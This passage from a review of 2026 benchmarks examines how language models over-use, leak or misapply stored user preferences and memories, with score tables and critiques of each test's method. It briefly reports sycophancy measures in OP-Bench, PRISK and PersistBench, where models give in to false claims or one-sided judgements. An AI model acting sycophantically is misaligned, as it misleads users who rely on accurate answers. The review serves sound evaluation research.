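| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Three of the four models did worse than chance (one in three) at labelling preferences they should have ignored. Qwen2.5-7B seems to have labelled nearly every preference Support, and GPT-4.1 seems to have favoured Dominate. In their written answers, the three larger models used irrelevant preferences more than 90% of the time.

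These scores are less precise than they look. Every label score is a multiple of 0.02, and the published overall scores are plain averages of the three labels, which suggests that Feng and colleagues used about 50 items per label rather than all 953. On 50 items, GPT-5's 0.12 would be six correct responses and Qwen2.5-7B's 0.06 would be three. The human score is also somewhat inflated, because the test set contains only items whose labels the annotators had agreed with or later accepted. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the gap between 0.86 and 0.12.

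A real memory holds many preferences at once. With three to eight irrelevant preferences in memory, people labelled the whole set correctly 75% of the time and GPT-5 never did. A single mistake makes the whole set wrong, which partly explains these scores. People labelled individual preferences correctly 94% of the time, and at that rate they would get a set of five right about 73% of the time. But GPT-5 labelled only 26% of the individual preferences correctly.

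### Comparing answers with and without memory

Another way to detect intrusion is to give the same model the same question with and without information about the user. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, did this with LoCoMo, an existing collection of long conversations. They treated one speaker in each conversation as the user, and memory systems stored what that person had said. Their 1,700 test questions cover three faults, and a higher score is better for each:

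- **Irrelevance (418 questions).** An LLM judge checks whether the answer avoids needless personal references. Most of the questions have nothing to do with the user's interests, but 100 "baiting" questions sound related without being about the user.
- **Repetition (882 questions).** The model answers several different questions about one of the user's interests. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between the embeddings of the answers.
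- **Sycophancy (400 questions).** A judge checks whether the model gives in to false claims or one-sided moral judgements.

Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 out of 100 overall. It scored 56.0 with a simple system that looks up stored passages similar to the question, and about 41 with either MemU or MEMOS, which build summaries and profiles of the user. Across six models and four memory systems, adding memory lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. The largest drop among the four models with a full breakdown was 53.2%, so the 61.1% drop presumably came from DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-235B.

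The exact percentages are doubtful. For GPT-4o-mini, the overall score equals the equally weighted average of the three faults when the model has no memory or uses the simple system, but not when it uses the other systems. That average gives a drop of 48.8% with MemU instead of the published 51.3%. The conclusion still holds, but small differences between systems mean little.

Hu and colleagues say that more elaborate memory systems tend to over-personalise more. The simple lookup did the least damage in all four models, but it also helped less. On LoCoMo's own questions about the user's past, GPT-4o-mini scored 77.9 with MEMOS and 48.7 with simple lookup. The elaborate systems may just give the model more material to use well or badly. One system, Mem0, doesn't fit this explanation, because it scored only 6.1 on LoCoMo and still lowered GPT-4o-mini's OP-Bench score to 46.3.

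A model without memory gets an irrelevance score of nearly 100 because it has no personal information to bring up, so the scores with memory are more informative. On questions unrelated to the user, GPT-4o-mini scored 77.6 with simple lookup and 38.0 with MemU. The memory systems contributed to these lower scores by returning entries even when none matched the question. The repetition score is harder to interpret because some repetition is appropriate. A vegan who asks for ten different meals should get ten without meat, which makes the answers more alike.

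Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, separated the effects of a user profile from those of memories of earlier chats. Their August 2026 test, PRISK, has each of 13 models answer with no user information, with the profile, with the memories, and with both. Preferences are one of the profile's ten attributes, which also include age, job, health and mood.

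For irrelevant personalisation, an LLM judge looks for needless references to the profile, and a score of 100 means it found none. The score for narrowing is useful-item recall, the share of suggestions useful to a user that appear in the answer. To identify the useful suggestions, Wang and colleagues combined 100 requests for advice with 50 invented users. For each request, they pooled the suggestions from all the models' answers, about 20 per request, and marked which ones would be useful to each user. If ten suggestions would be useful to a user and her answer contains four of them, recall is 40%. PRISK also has a sycophancy score.

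| Model | No needless references, with profile | No needless references, with memories | Recall, no user information | Recall, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 100 | 87.4 | 34.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.3 | 100 | 86.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.5 | 99.3 | 86.2 | 40.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 99.6 | 83.0 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 98.6 | 71.3 | 37.0 |

Across the 13 models, adding both the profile and the memories lowered the score for needless references by an average of 45.9 points and recall by an average of 41.7 points. GPT-5.4 seldom mentioned the profile without need, but it lost more recall than any other model when given one. Its users would see no odd remarks about their job or health, and they couldn't know which suggestions were missing.

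Whether this narrowing is a fault depends on what the user wants. Recall carries no penalty for length, so a generic list of fifteen ideas will usually score higher than five ideas that the model has chosen and explained for this person, even though many people would prefer the five. A stronger complaint is that the chance of losing a useful suggestion varied with the user's gender, age and physical health, as Wang and colleagues found. The size of the effect is also uncertain. A regression on 200 combinations of user and request apparently puts the profile's effect on recall at 5.5 points, while the main results show falls of 27 to 53 points.

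Memories of earlier chats hardly affected needless references in PRISK but made results much worse in OP-Bench, probably because the tests are designed differently. In PRISK's memory condition, a router first decides from the request alone whether to fetch memories, so it may fetch none when the request needs no personal information. The PRISK judge also checks for attributes from the profile, so it could miss an irrelevant detail from an old chat.

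### Requests chosen to provoke leakage

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for cases that models would handle badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote sets of memories with a request for each, and a search program repeatedly varied the cases that caused the worst failures in three target models. The researchers then tried the best candidates on three further models, added harmless memories to make the sets more realistic, and checked every case by hand.

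The result is 500 cases. Of these, 200 test for leakage across domains, where a memory from one area of life, such as school, shapes an answer about another, such as health. Another 200 test for sycophancy. The remaining 100 are controls, where the model needs the memory to answer well.

An LLM judge rates leakage from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more is a failure. Each model answers three times and fails the case if any one answer fails. The control uses a single answer, and partial use of the needed memories counts as failure. These are the failure rates for some of the 18 models:

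| Model | Leakage | Needed memory missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 4.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 91.0% | 12.0% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 16.5% |

A model that uses memory less will also leak less, so GPT-4o's low leakage is less impressive given its 53% in the last column. This may also explain a little of GPT-5.2's lead. Still, a model can do fairly well on both measures, as Claude Opus 4.5 did. Across all 18 models, lower leakage was only weakly associated with more missed memories (a correlation of −0.38).

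Counting a case as failed if any of its three answers leaks raises the leakage rates. A model that fails 53% of cases could be leaking in as few as 22% of its individual answers, if the risk were the same in every case. The cases also come from a search for failures, so the rates don't estimate how often leakage happens in daily use. Pulipaka and colleagues say they curated the leakage cases to be challenging.

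Unlike PERG, PersistBench includes a control that swaps memories at random between cases. Swapping reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 12. The swapped memories were still fluent sentences about a person, so most of the leakage depends on which memory is paired with which request, rather than on input length or the mere presence of personal text.

Models failed on 52.5% of the pairings that share a phrase and 47.4% of those that share only a broad theme. In a third group, they failed 45.1% of the time by applying the user's traits to somebody else, for example by treating a colleague with a similar problem as having the user's temperament.

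### One preference in two situations

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, September 2026) tests whether a model can tell when a preference is relevant if everything else is the same. It uses 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same request and the same preference, which remains true in both, but the preference should guide only one of the answers. Tests that use separate sets of cases for over-use and under-use do not show whether a model can make this distinction.

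In one pair, the user thinks food is worth ordering only if it is mouth-numbingly hot, and asks, "What should I order?" In the first situation, she is choosing her own dinner at a noodle place and isn't sharing her bowl. In the second, she is sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce. Other pairs change the time or money available, the person the recommendation is for, or the user's physical state. Along with the preference, the model always receives 15 other memories.

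The pairs support two tests. In the selection test, the model is given the same four replies in both situations. One follows the preference, one departs from it and says so, one departs from it without saying so, and one answers an unrelated question. In the generation test, the model writes its own answer, and DeepSeek V4 Flash judges whether the answer uses the preference and whether it suits the situation.

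Lu and colleagues define selectivity as the rate at which a model uses a preference where it fits minus the rate at which it uses it where it doesn't. Claude Opus 5 used preferences 76.4% of the time where they fit and 11.5% where they didn't, for a selectivity of 64.9 points. A model that always or never uses preferences scores 0, because its two rates are equal. A pair of situations, one where the preference fits and one where it doesn't, counts as a success only if the model handles both properly.

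| Model | Selection: used where it fits | Selection: used where it doesn't | Selection: pair success | Generation: used in both | Generation: pair success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0% | 18.3% | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1% | 18.4% | 58.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
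| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4% | 23.0% | 55.2% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6% | 20.3% | 54.1% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Most of the models selected suitable replies but wrote unsuitable ones themselves. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. In the second situation, her wristband has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 selected the reply that recommended the ordinary drip coffee, but when it wrote its own answer, it told her to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

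That example also shows that the labels can be debatable, since a person who drinks only one kind of coffee might well prefer to wait. The generation test is similarly strict, because even implicit use of the preference in the second situation counts against the model. A mild soup with chilli oil on the side for the user might fail, although it would suit both diners. Compromises like this probably account for some of the 71% to 92% of pairs in which models used the preference in both situations.

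The evidence that the labels are right is also limited, because the version of the test that the models answered was checked mainly by automatic methods. Two annotators agreed 99.25% of the time about whether the preference applied in 200 pairs, but Lu and colleagues had revised the situations in those pairs after testing the models.

The selection scores partly measure common sense. When Lu and colleagues removed the memory block, GPT-6 Astra's selectivity fell only from 56.6 to 30.3 points, and four other models kept between 28 and 37 points. Without the memory, the models couldn't know the preference, but they could still make obvious choices, such as a mild soup for a table companion with hiccups. The generation scores, by contrast, depended mostly on the memory. In situations where the preference didn't fit, GPT-6 Astra averaged 67.4 with the memory and 11.3 without it, on a scale from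 0 (no use of the preference) to 100.

Giving the models fewer memories didn't reliably help either. When the input contained only the preference and four related memories, four of the five models Lu and colleagues tested chose the misplaced preference slightly more often.

PairPref provides further evidence against using topic to decide when to apply a preference. A filter given the preference, the request and the situation labeled the preference relevant in both situations in 98.6% of pairs. These labels were right in a sense, since a taste for hot food, for example, is always relevant to ordering dinner. The filter also produced separate decisions on whether to apply the preference, which reached a selectivity of 62.7 points.

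### Scoring every statement in memory

A stored profile often mixes several statements in one paragraph, and they may deserve very different treatment. *MEMCALIB* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores each statement separately. A statement's target is Ignore (0) if it should leave no trace in the answer, Bound (1) if it should have a limited, local influence, and Control (2) if it should determine an important part of the answer. A judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then assigns one of the same three levels to the influence each statement actually had.

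Two totals follow for each answer:

- over-use, O = the sum of (actual − target) over statements with too much influence
- under-use, U = the sum of (target − actual) over statements with too little

The score for the answer is 0.5^(O + U), so every step in either direction halves it.

Suppose the vegan user asks for a dinner plan. Her profile says she is vegan (Control), likes spicy food (Bound), owns a bicycle (Ignore) and is disputing her tax assessment (Ignore). The assistant produces a vegan plan in which every dish is built around chillies, and suggests cycling to the shop. This moves spicy food from Bound to Control and the bicycle from Ignore to Bound, so O = 2, U = 0 and the score is 0.25. If the assistant had also ignored that she was vegan, U would be 2 and the score about 0.06.

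Cao and colleagues built MemCalib from eight public question-answering datasets covering health, general assistance and coding. They moved part of each question's background into memory and added statements that the models should ignore. Many of the statements are therefore facts or constraints rather than preferences, so MemCalib is evidence about the use of memory in general. Language models did most of the construction and labelling. The published scores below combine the three fields and cover 1,500 test questions, which the tested models answered with reasoning switched off.

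| Model | Average score | Every statement right | Some over-use | Some under-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3 | 28.4% | 53.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.4 | 19.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.0 | 18.0% | 68.3% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 34.2 | 17.8% | 66.1% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 15.3% | 50.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26.5 | 12.2% | 80.2% | 31.1% |

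Even the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave every statement its proper weight in just over a quarter of its answers. Every model except Qwen3-8B over-used statements more often than it under-used them. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 96.7% of 150 sampled judgements, and most of the disagreements were between Bound and Control. The distinction between using a statement and ignoring it, which matters most here, seems easier to judge than the one between Bound and Control.

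### Whether stronger models do worse

Feng and colleagues report an "inverse scaling effect", meaning that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their results support this only in part. When the task was to choose a label, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, was the worst of the four at identifying preferences to ignore. It was the best at ignoring them in written answers, scoring 0.38 while the others scored 0.08 or less. But it followed only 66% of the preferences it was supposed to follow, so it may have used memory less overall.

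Four models from three companies can't settle the matter anyway, because they differ in their training data and methods as well as in strength. Comparisons within one company's family of models are more informative, and they point both ways:

- In PRISK, larger open models made fewer needless references to the profile. Scores rose from 46.8 for Qwen3-4B to 60.0 for Qwen3-32B, with a small dip in between, and from 40.1 to 45.5 between the two sizes of Llama 3.1.
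- Also in PRISK, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 10.7, did far worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 79.8.
- In PersistBench, leakage was similar for a small and a large Llama model, but GPT-OSS-120B leaked more than GPT-OSS-20B.

Cao and colleagues point out that Qwen3-8B outscored the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in MemCalib. This comparison is also confounded, because the models belong to different generations and the larger one uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time (the "A3B" in its name).

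Model size therefore predicts little. A more consistent pattern is that some smaller or older models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o, leave out much of what they should use, so they look restrained when a score counts only over-use. Among the newer models, GPT-5.2 had the lowest leakage in PersistBench and GPT-5.6 Sol had the best overall score in MemCalib, which is evidence against a general rule that stronger models do worse.

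### Which tests a model could pass by ignoring preferences

An assistant can avoid intrusive answers most simply by never using preferences. It would then do very well on several of these scores, even though it would be useless to the vegan user.

| Test | Source of preferences | What gets a score | Is under-use penalised? | Among the newest models | Could a model pass by ignoring every preference? |
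|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, RPEval | GPT-4.1, working backwards from requests | A label or a written answer | Yes | GPT-5 | No |
| Hu and colleagues, OP-Bench | Long conversations from LoCoMo | One answer, or a group of answers for repetition | Only through LoCoMo, separately | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Largely |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, PersistBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a search for failures | A request, over three answers | Yes, in 100 separate cases | GPT-5.2 | The leakage part, but not the control |
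| Wang and colleagues, PRISK | Reddit posts and invented profiles | One answer, or the suggestions in it | No | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues, PairPref | 45 preferences, with situations by GPT-5.5 | A pair of situations | Yes | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 | No |
| Cao and colleagues, MemCalib | Background taken out of existing questions, plus distractors | Each statement, then the whole answer | Yes | GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max | No |

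RPEval's published averages give the three labels equal weight, so a model can't score well by labelling everything Ignore. Such a model would be right on 691 of the 953 test items, or 73%, but its average score would be only a third.

In PRISK, the models did best on both main scores when they had no user information, and the test never requires them to use a profile. PRISK is therefore a reasonable measure of the side effects of personalisation, but a developer who tuned an assistant on it alone would end up removing personalisation.

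PersistBench and PairPref both penalise a model for ignoring information it needs, but only PairPref matches each case that calls for a preference with a related case that doesn't. Suppose a model uses preferences correctly in 80% of the cases that call for them and leaves them out in 80% of the cases that don't. Unrelated cases give a researcher only those two figures. PairPref also measures how often the model handles both cases in a pair correctly, which could be anywhere from 60% to 80% of pairs.

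## Tests with conflicting preferences

An assistant can handle an irrelevant preference by leaving it out. A conflicting preference is harder, because it does bear on the request and something has to give way. The vegan user who likes jokes and short answers could run into three such conflicts in a week:

- **With the reader.** Her jokes don't suit the letter to the tax office.
- **With the request.** She asks for a full explanation of her pension options, although her saved preference is for short answers.
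- **With another preference.** In March she told the assistant that she liked jokes, and in June that she had had enough of them.

Tests of these conflicts differ in what should take priority: the reader, the request, the latest statement or, in one test, neither side. A preference can also conflict with the facts, but then it is usually clear which should take priority.

### When the text is for someone else

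BenchPreS, which Yoon and colleagues released in March 2026, tests models only on messages to other people. Its 39 situations include applying to a bank loan officer for a personal loan and negotiating a lease with a landlord. Ten invented users each have a memory of about 152 entries. In each memory, five entries are preferences about how the assistant responds, and the rest are facts that a message may need, such as the user's finances.

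Combining every user with every situation gives 390 messages, and checking each message for five preferences gives 1,950 judgements. On average, 1.7 of the five preferences suit the message.

The input begins with the memory, accompanied by OpenAI's wording from September 2025, under which memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". The model must output only the message, so it can't joke with the user while keeping the letter serious, as a tactful assistant might in a chat.

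The misapplication rate is the share of unsuitable preferences that appear in the messages, and the appropriate application rate is the share of suitable preferences that appear. Suppose humour, emojis and the nickname "Rambo" are unsuitable for a letter, while bold type and short paragraphs are suitable. A letter with a joke and bold type, but none of the other three, has a misapplication rate of 1/3 and an appropriate application rate of 1/2.

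Yoon and colleagues tested ten models, with three responses per message. These are the averages for seven of them:

| Model | Misapplication | Appropriate application | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.48% | 88.69% | 2.21 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 84.62% | 82.85% | −1.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.28% | 87.40% | 13.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.15% | 87.63% | 26.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.99% | 87.93% | 34.94 |
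| GPT-5.2 | 40.95% | 87.33% | 46.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.49% | 49.77% | 11.28 |

Mistral 7B misapplied the fewest preferences, but only because it used preferences less often, and it also left out half of those that suited the message. Gemini 3 Pro applied suitable preferences most often, but it applied unsuitable ones almost as often, so it was barely selective. GPT-5.2 was the most selective, but its messages still contained an average of about 1.4 preferences that it should have withheld. All ten models could list the preferences when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain these results.

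Yoon and colleagues conclude that models follow all preferences more strongly or all less strongly, because the models that apply more suitable preferences also misapply more. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between the two rates, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.49 across the ten models but only about 0.07 without Mistral 7B. GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all applied between 87% and 88% of suitable preferences, but their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 74%, so a model can evidently withhold more unsuitable preferences without losing the suitable ones.

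In one failure, a model writing for a user who liked humour headed a loan application "Turning a Plot Twist into a Comeback" and greeted the bank's loan officer as "Financial Wizard". In another, a model told a tenant-screening company that the user's rental history was as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention. Every model for which Yoon and colleagues give a breakdown often used emojis and nicknames where they were unsuitable, whereas GPT-5.2 was fairly good at withholding an unsuitable role or style.

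Some messages also became less effective. An LLM judge rated how well each message achieved its purpose, from 1 to 5. With the preferences in memory, the average fell from 4.86 to 3.75 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 4.64 to 4.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 4.73, although it misapplied 61% of the unsuitable preferences. Apparently, a message can contain an out-of-place joke and still cover everything it needs to, at least by the judge's ratings, though a human recipient such as a loan officer might rate it lower.

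Newer models have replaced several of those in the table. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) tests newer open models, including Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, on the BenchPreS data, but it uses different metrics, so its results can't be used to update these rates.

### What leaving out the unclear cases does

BenchPreS puts the expectations of the setting above the user's preferences. This is a sensible default because the message goes out in the user's name and she faces the consequences if it offends. But she may know the reader better than the assistant does. If a tenant and her landlord have joked with each other for ten years, both might find a stiff letter odd. Annotators who picture different landlords would label the case differently. They could also disagree about unusual formatting, which some people find easier to read and others find unprofessional.

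BenchPreS leaves out such doubtful cases, so its remaining errors are hard to excuse. "Financial Wizard", for example, is clearly wrong. A misapplication rate of 41% on clear cases is therefore worse than the same rate on doubtful ones would be.

The filter also limits how well the rates generalize to a wider range of messages. If the ten situations that Yoon and colleagues dropped contained as many unsuitable preferences per situation as the other 39, GPT-5.2's misapplication rate over all 49 could be anywhere from 33%, with no errors in the extra situations, to 53%, with every possible error. Gemini 3 Pro's could be anywhere from 69% to 89%. GPT-5.2's rate would still be lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, but the 8-point gap between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 might disappear. Dropping 5.7% of the candidate preferences matters less.

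The remaining preferences are also probably more extreme than most people's. Annotators easily agree that a comedian's voice or a school newsletter's format does not belong in a legal document, but they would agree less about a warm tone, which is a much more common request. The rates therefore describe how models treat conspicuous preferences and may not accurately predict how they treat milder ones.

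### When the request asks for something else

*Beyond Preference Following* (Ji, Sun and Lu, October 2026) tests what happens when a saved preference conflicts with a request. Its benchmark, PCA-Bench, has 64 tasks in which a model rewrites a short source text. Each request has hard requirements, which every acceptable answer must meet, and soft goals, which make an answer better. In one task, the source text is about a workshop moving to Room 6 because of floor repairs. The model must write a notice that includes the practical details and preferably opens with the new room and the start time.

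Each task comes with four preferences, one for each possible relation to the request. In the table below, the Tradeoff example is from PCA-Bench and the other three are illustrations.

| Relation | Meaning | Example for the workshop notice |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | One answer can fully satisfy both | The user likes plain, polite wording |
| Tradeoff | The preference competes with a soft goal | The user wants the reason for a move before the new details |
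| Direct Conflict | Following the preference breaks a hard requirement | The user wants notices to leave out details such as entrances |
| Irrelevant | The preference is about some other kind of writing | The user wants vivid imagery in journal entries |

To check these relations, Ji and colleagues gave reference answers two scores from 1 to 5, one for the soft goals and one for the preference. A preference is Compatible if some acceptable answer gets 5 on both. It is a Tradeoff if an acceptable answer gets at least 4 on both but none gets 5 on both. In a Direct Conflict, no answer that meets the hard requirements gets at least 4 on the preference.

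When scoring the models, one judgement covers the task, without access to the user's profile, and another covers the preference. Keeping the two apart allows for three kinds of error:

- **Harmful override.** In a Direct Conflict, the answer breaks a requirement and also follows the conflicting preference.
- **Failed reconciliation.** In a Tradeoff, the answer fails at the task, the preference or both.
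- **Irrelevant leakage.** The answer carries over a preference from another kind of writing, with nothing in the request or source to justify it.

If a model wraps its output in forbidden formatting unrelated to the preference, that is an ordinary task failure, not an override.

### How matched profiles isolate the effect

Each model does every task under four conditions: with no profile, with only the preference being tested, with other writing preferences added, and with irrelevant personal details added as well. The source, request and scoring stay the same, so researchers can compare a model's answers when only the information about the user changes.

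In the run without a profile, models still satisfied between 33% and 41% of the Compatible preferences and about a fifth of the Irrelevant ones. A test that counted every satisfied preference as a use of memory would therefore overstate the effect of memory.

Ji and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with GLM-5.3-Flash as the judge. The figures below combine answers from all three models in the three conditions that included a profile, for a total of 576 answers per relation.

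| Relation | What counts as success | Success | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | Task done, preference followed | 89.1% | 4.2% unresolved |
| Tradeoff | Task done, preference followed | 70.5% | 17.2% did the task but did not follow the preference |
| Direct Conflict | Task done, preference set aside | 91.0% | 3.6% harmful override, 4.2% other task failures |
| Irrelevant | Task done, preference kept out | 87.7% | No confirmed leakage, 10.4% unresolved |

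Nineteen of the 21 harmful overrides came from DeepSeek. For instance, when a request required exact quotations, it turned them into indirect speech. In every case where an override occurred, the model had met the requirement without a profile, which suggests that the preference caused the override. Ji and colleagues caution, however, that an override alone doesn't prove the cause.

Harmful overrides in PCA-Bench are much rarer than misapplied preferences in BenchPreS. The newer models tested on PCA-Bench explain at most part of the difference, because when writing their own answers, the equally recent models that Lu and colleagues tested on PairPref usually applied a preference even where it didn't fit. A likelier explanation is that PCA-Bench states its hard requirements in the request. A model that reads "quote both speakers exactly" doesn't have to work out that paraphrase is unwelcome.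 In BenchPreS, the model has to infer that loan officers expect a serious letter, and in PairPref it has to infer from the situation that the usual preference no longer fits.

The lack of confirmed leakage has a similar explanation. Each preference in PCA-Bench specifies the kind of writing it covers, such as notices about a change of room, so a model can rule out the irrelevant ones by reading them. Real users rarely specify this when, for example, they ask an assistant for vivid writing but want it only in their journal. The judge also could not decide whether leakage had occurred in 51 of the 576 answers, so the true rate could be as high as 9%.

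### The price of satisfying both

A high success rate can mislead when a task involves tradeoffs. To compare quality fairly, Ji and colleagues used 83 combinations of task and profile in which all three models had succeeded. They compared each answer with the same model's answer without a profile.

| Model | Tradeoff success | Mean change in task quality (1–5 scale) | Harmful override in Direct Conflict |
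|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.6% | −0.46 | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 67.7% | −0.28 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.2% | −0.29 | 9.9% |

Gemini satisfied both the task and the preference most often, but its answers also lost the most quality. Preferences about order lowered quality the most, by an average of 0.66 points, because they pushed the requested result or next step further down in the answer. Preferences for extra explanation lowered it by only 0.32 points.

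Whether this loss is a fault depends on whose standard applies. The task judge wasn't given the user's preferences, so it marked down a notice that opened with the floor repairs even if the user would have preferred that. By definition, a Tradeoff has no answer that is perfect by both standards. A reader who just wants to find the room would agree with the judge, but the person who asked for the notice might not.

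Adding irrelevant personal details to the profiles left the overall success rate for Tradeoffs at 74.7% across 170 matched pairs, because 14 pairs went from success to failure and 14 went from failure to success. As with breakage in PERG, some of these switches may have nothing to do with the content of the profile. The test can't rule this out because each model answered each input only once and there was no control with filler text.

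When a request directly conflicts with a saved preference, most people would follow the request because it is more recent and more specific. The user who asks for a full explanation of her pension options should get one. The exception is a preference that works as a safety rule. If a user with a peanut allergy asks for a satay recipe, the assistant should at least raise the problem before following the request. Annotators would disagree more often about whether part of a request is a requirement or only a suggestion. In the workshop task, opening with the room and time is a suggestion, but an annotator who read it as a requirement would change the label from Tradeoff to Direct Conflict.

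### When two preferences disagree

PrefEval, from which PERG took its irrelevant preferences, produced an unexpected result about users who contradict themselves. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, on 20 topics such as travel and shopping. Each preference comes in three forms, one stated and two implied, making 3,000 pairs in all. The researchers inserted up to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of real conversations about other things between the preference and the question.

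The questions invite answers that break the preference. A user who dislikes jazz, for example, asks what to do in New Orleans. An answer counts as correct if it avoids four errors:

- It goes against the preference without mentioning it.
- It invents a different preference and breaks the real one.
- It mentions the right preference and then contradicts it.
- It gives no useful recommendation.

Claude 3 Sonnet served as the judge, and a manual check of 200 of its evaluations found errors in 5%. Without a reminder about the user's preferences, most models were correct less than 10% of the time after ten turns of other conversation. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

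Zhao and colleagues then had the user state preferences on other topics as well, and Claude 3 Sonnet, with a reminder in its prompt, followed the first preference more often. In another experiment, with five topics and conversations of 100 turns, the user stated the opposite of the original preference before stating the original. The model followed the original more often than when it was the only preference, and more often than when the extra preference didn't conflict with it. The researchers guess that several preferences together draw the model's attention to preferences in general.

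In the conflict experiment, an answer was correct if it followed the original preference, which the user had stated last. Following the latest statement is reasonable when someone has changed her mind. But a model could pass without noticing any conflict, by relying on the more recent text. A model that noticed the conflict and asked which preference still held would probably fail, because an answer without a recommendation counts as unhelpful.

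The contradiction may also have worked as a reminder, since a user who says she loves jazz and later says she dislikes it has mentioned jazz twice. Reversing the order of the two statements would help separate these explanations. Because the preference was relevant to every question, the result shows better recall of preferences, not better judgement about when to use them.

### Whether later tests agree

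Later work provides little support for the finding outside its original setting. In PERG, adding irrelevant preferences made models less likely to follow the relevant one. In PCA-Bench, adding other writing preferences lowered the average score for following the target preference by 0.36 points in Tradeoffs cases and 0.08 points in Compatible cases.

These results may be consistent with PrefEval's. In a long conversation, a model can overlook an earlier preference, and adding more preferences may make the model more likely to use it. In PERG and PCA-Bench, the preference is already in a short profile, so adding others can only make the model less likely to use it.

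*When Context Changes* (2026) provides evidence that the position of a statement affects the answer. In its test, the user changes a preference and later mentions the old one, saying explicitly that it is out of date. When this mention was closer to the question and the messages were otherwise identical, Qwen2.5-7B gave the old preference in 36.7% of answers, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o never gave the old preference. A small model can thus be misled by the most recent mention of a preference, a tendency that would have raised its score in PrefEval's conflict experiment.

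People don't always announce that their preferences have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates 360 users over six months of conversation. In its main example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never says so. The model chooses among five replies, and when a preference has changed, one of them fits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply more than 25% of the time, the rate expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong replies.

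For two of the newest models, adding one sentence that stated the change in preference raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points. This partly fits PrefEval's result, since models handle a conflict better when the user states the new preference. But it means PrefEval's result is little evidence of how models handle changes the user does not state.

Scores in HorizonBench are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the conversation history. The correct reply is therefore rarely the one a model would choose by default. Ten of the 25 models did worse than random guessing.

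Whether a life event should override a stated preference is also debatable. Li, Paranjape and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six related preferences before and after each event the participants had planned. Only 17.5% of the events brought a large change in at least two of the six. Some simulated histories contain later hints of the new preference. Where the event is the only evidence, however, an assistant that kept to the stated preference would often be right about a real person.

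### Conflicts that no rule settles

Sometimes both preferences still hold, and it's unclear from the request which one applies. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 such cases. One question is how to reach a man named Greg quickly about work, when he likes to talk in person in one work setting and to get detailed texts in another. In other cases, a habit keeps starting and stopping, or two sources disagree, such as a written policy and a spoken exception to it. Many of the memories are therefore behaviour or records, not stated preferences.

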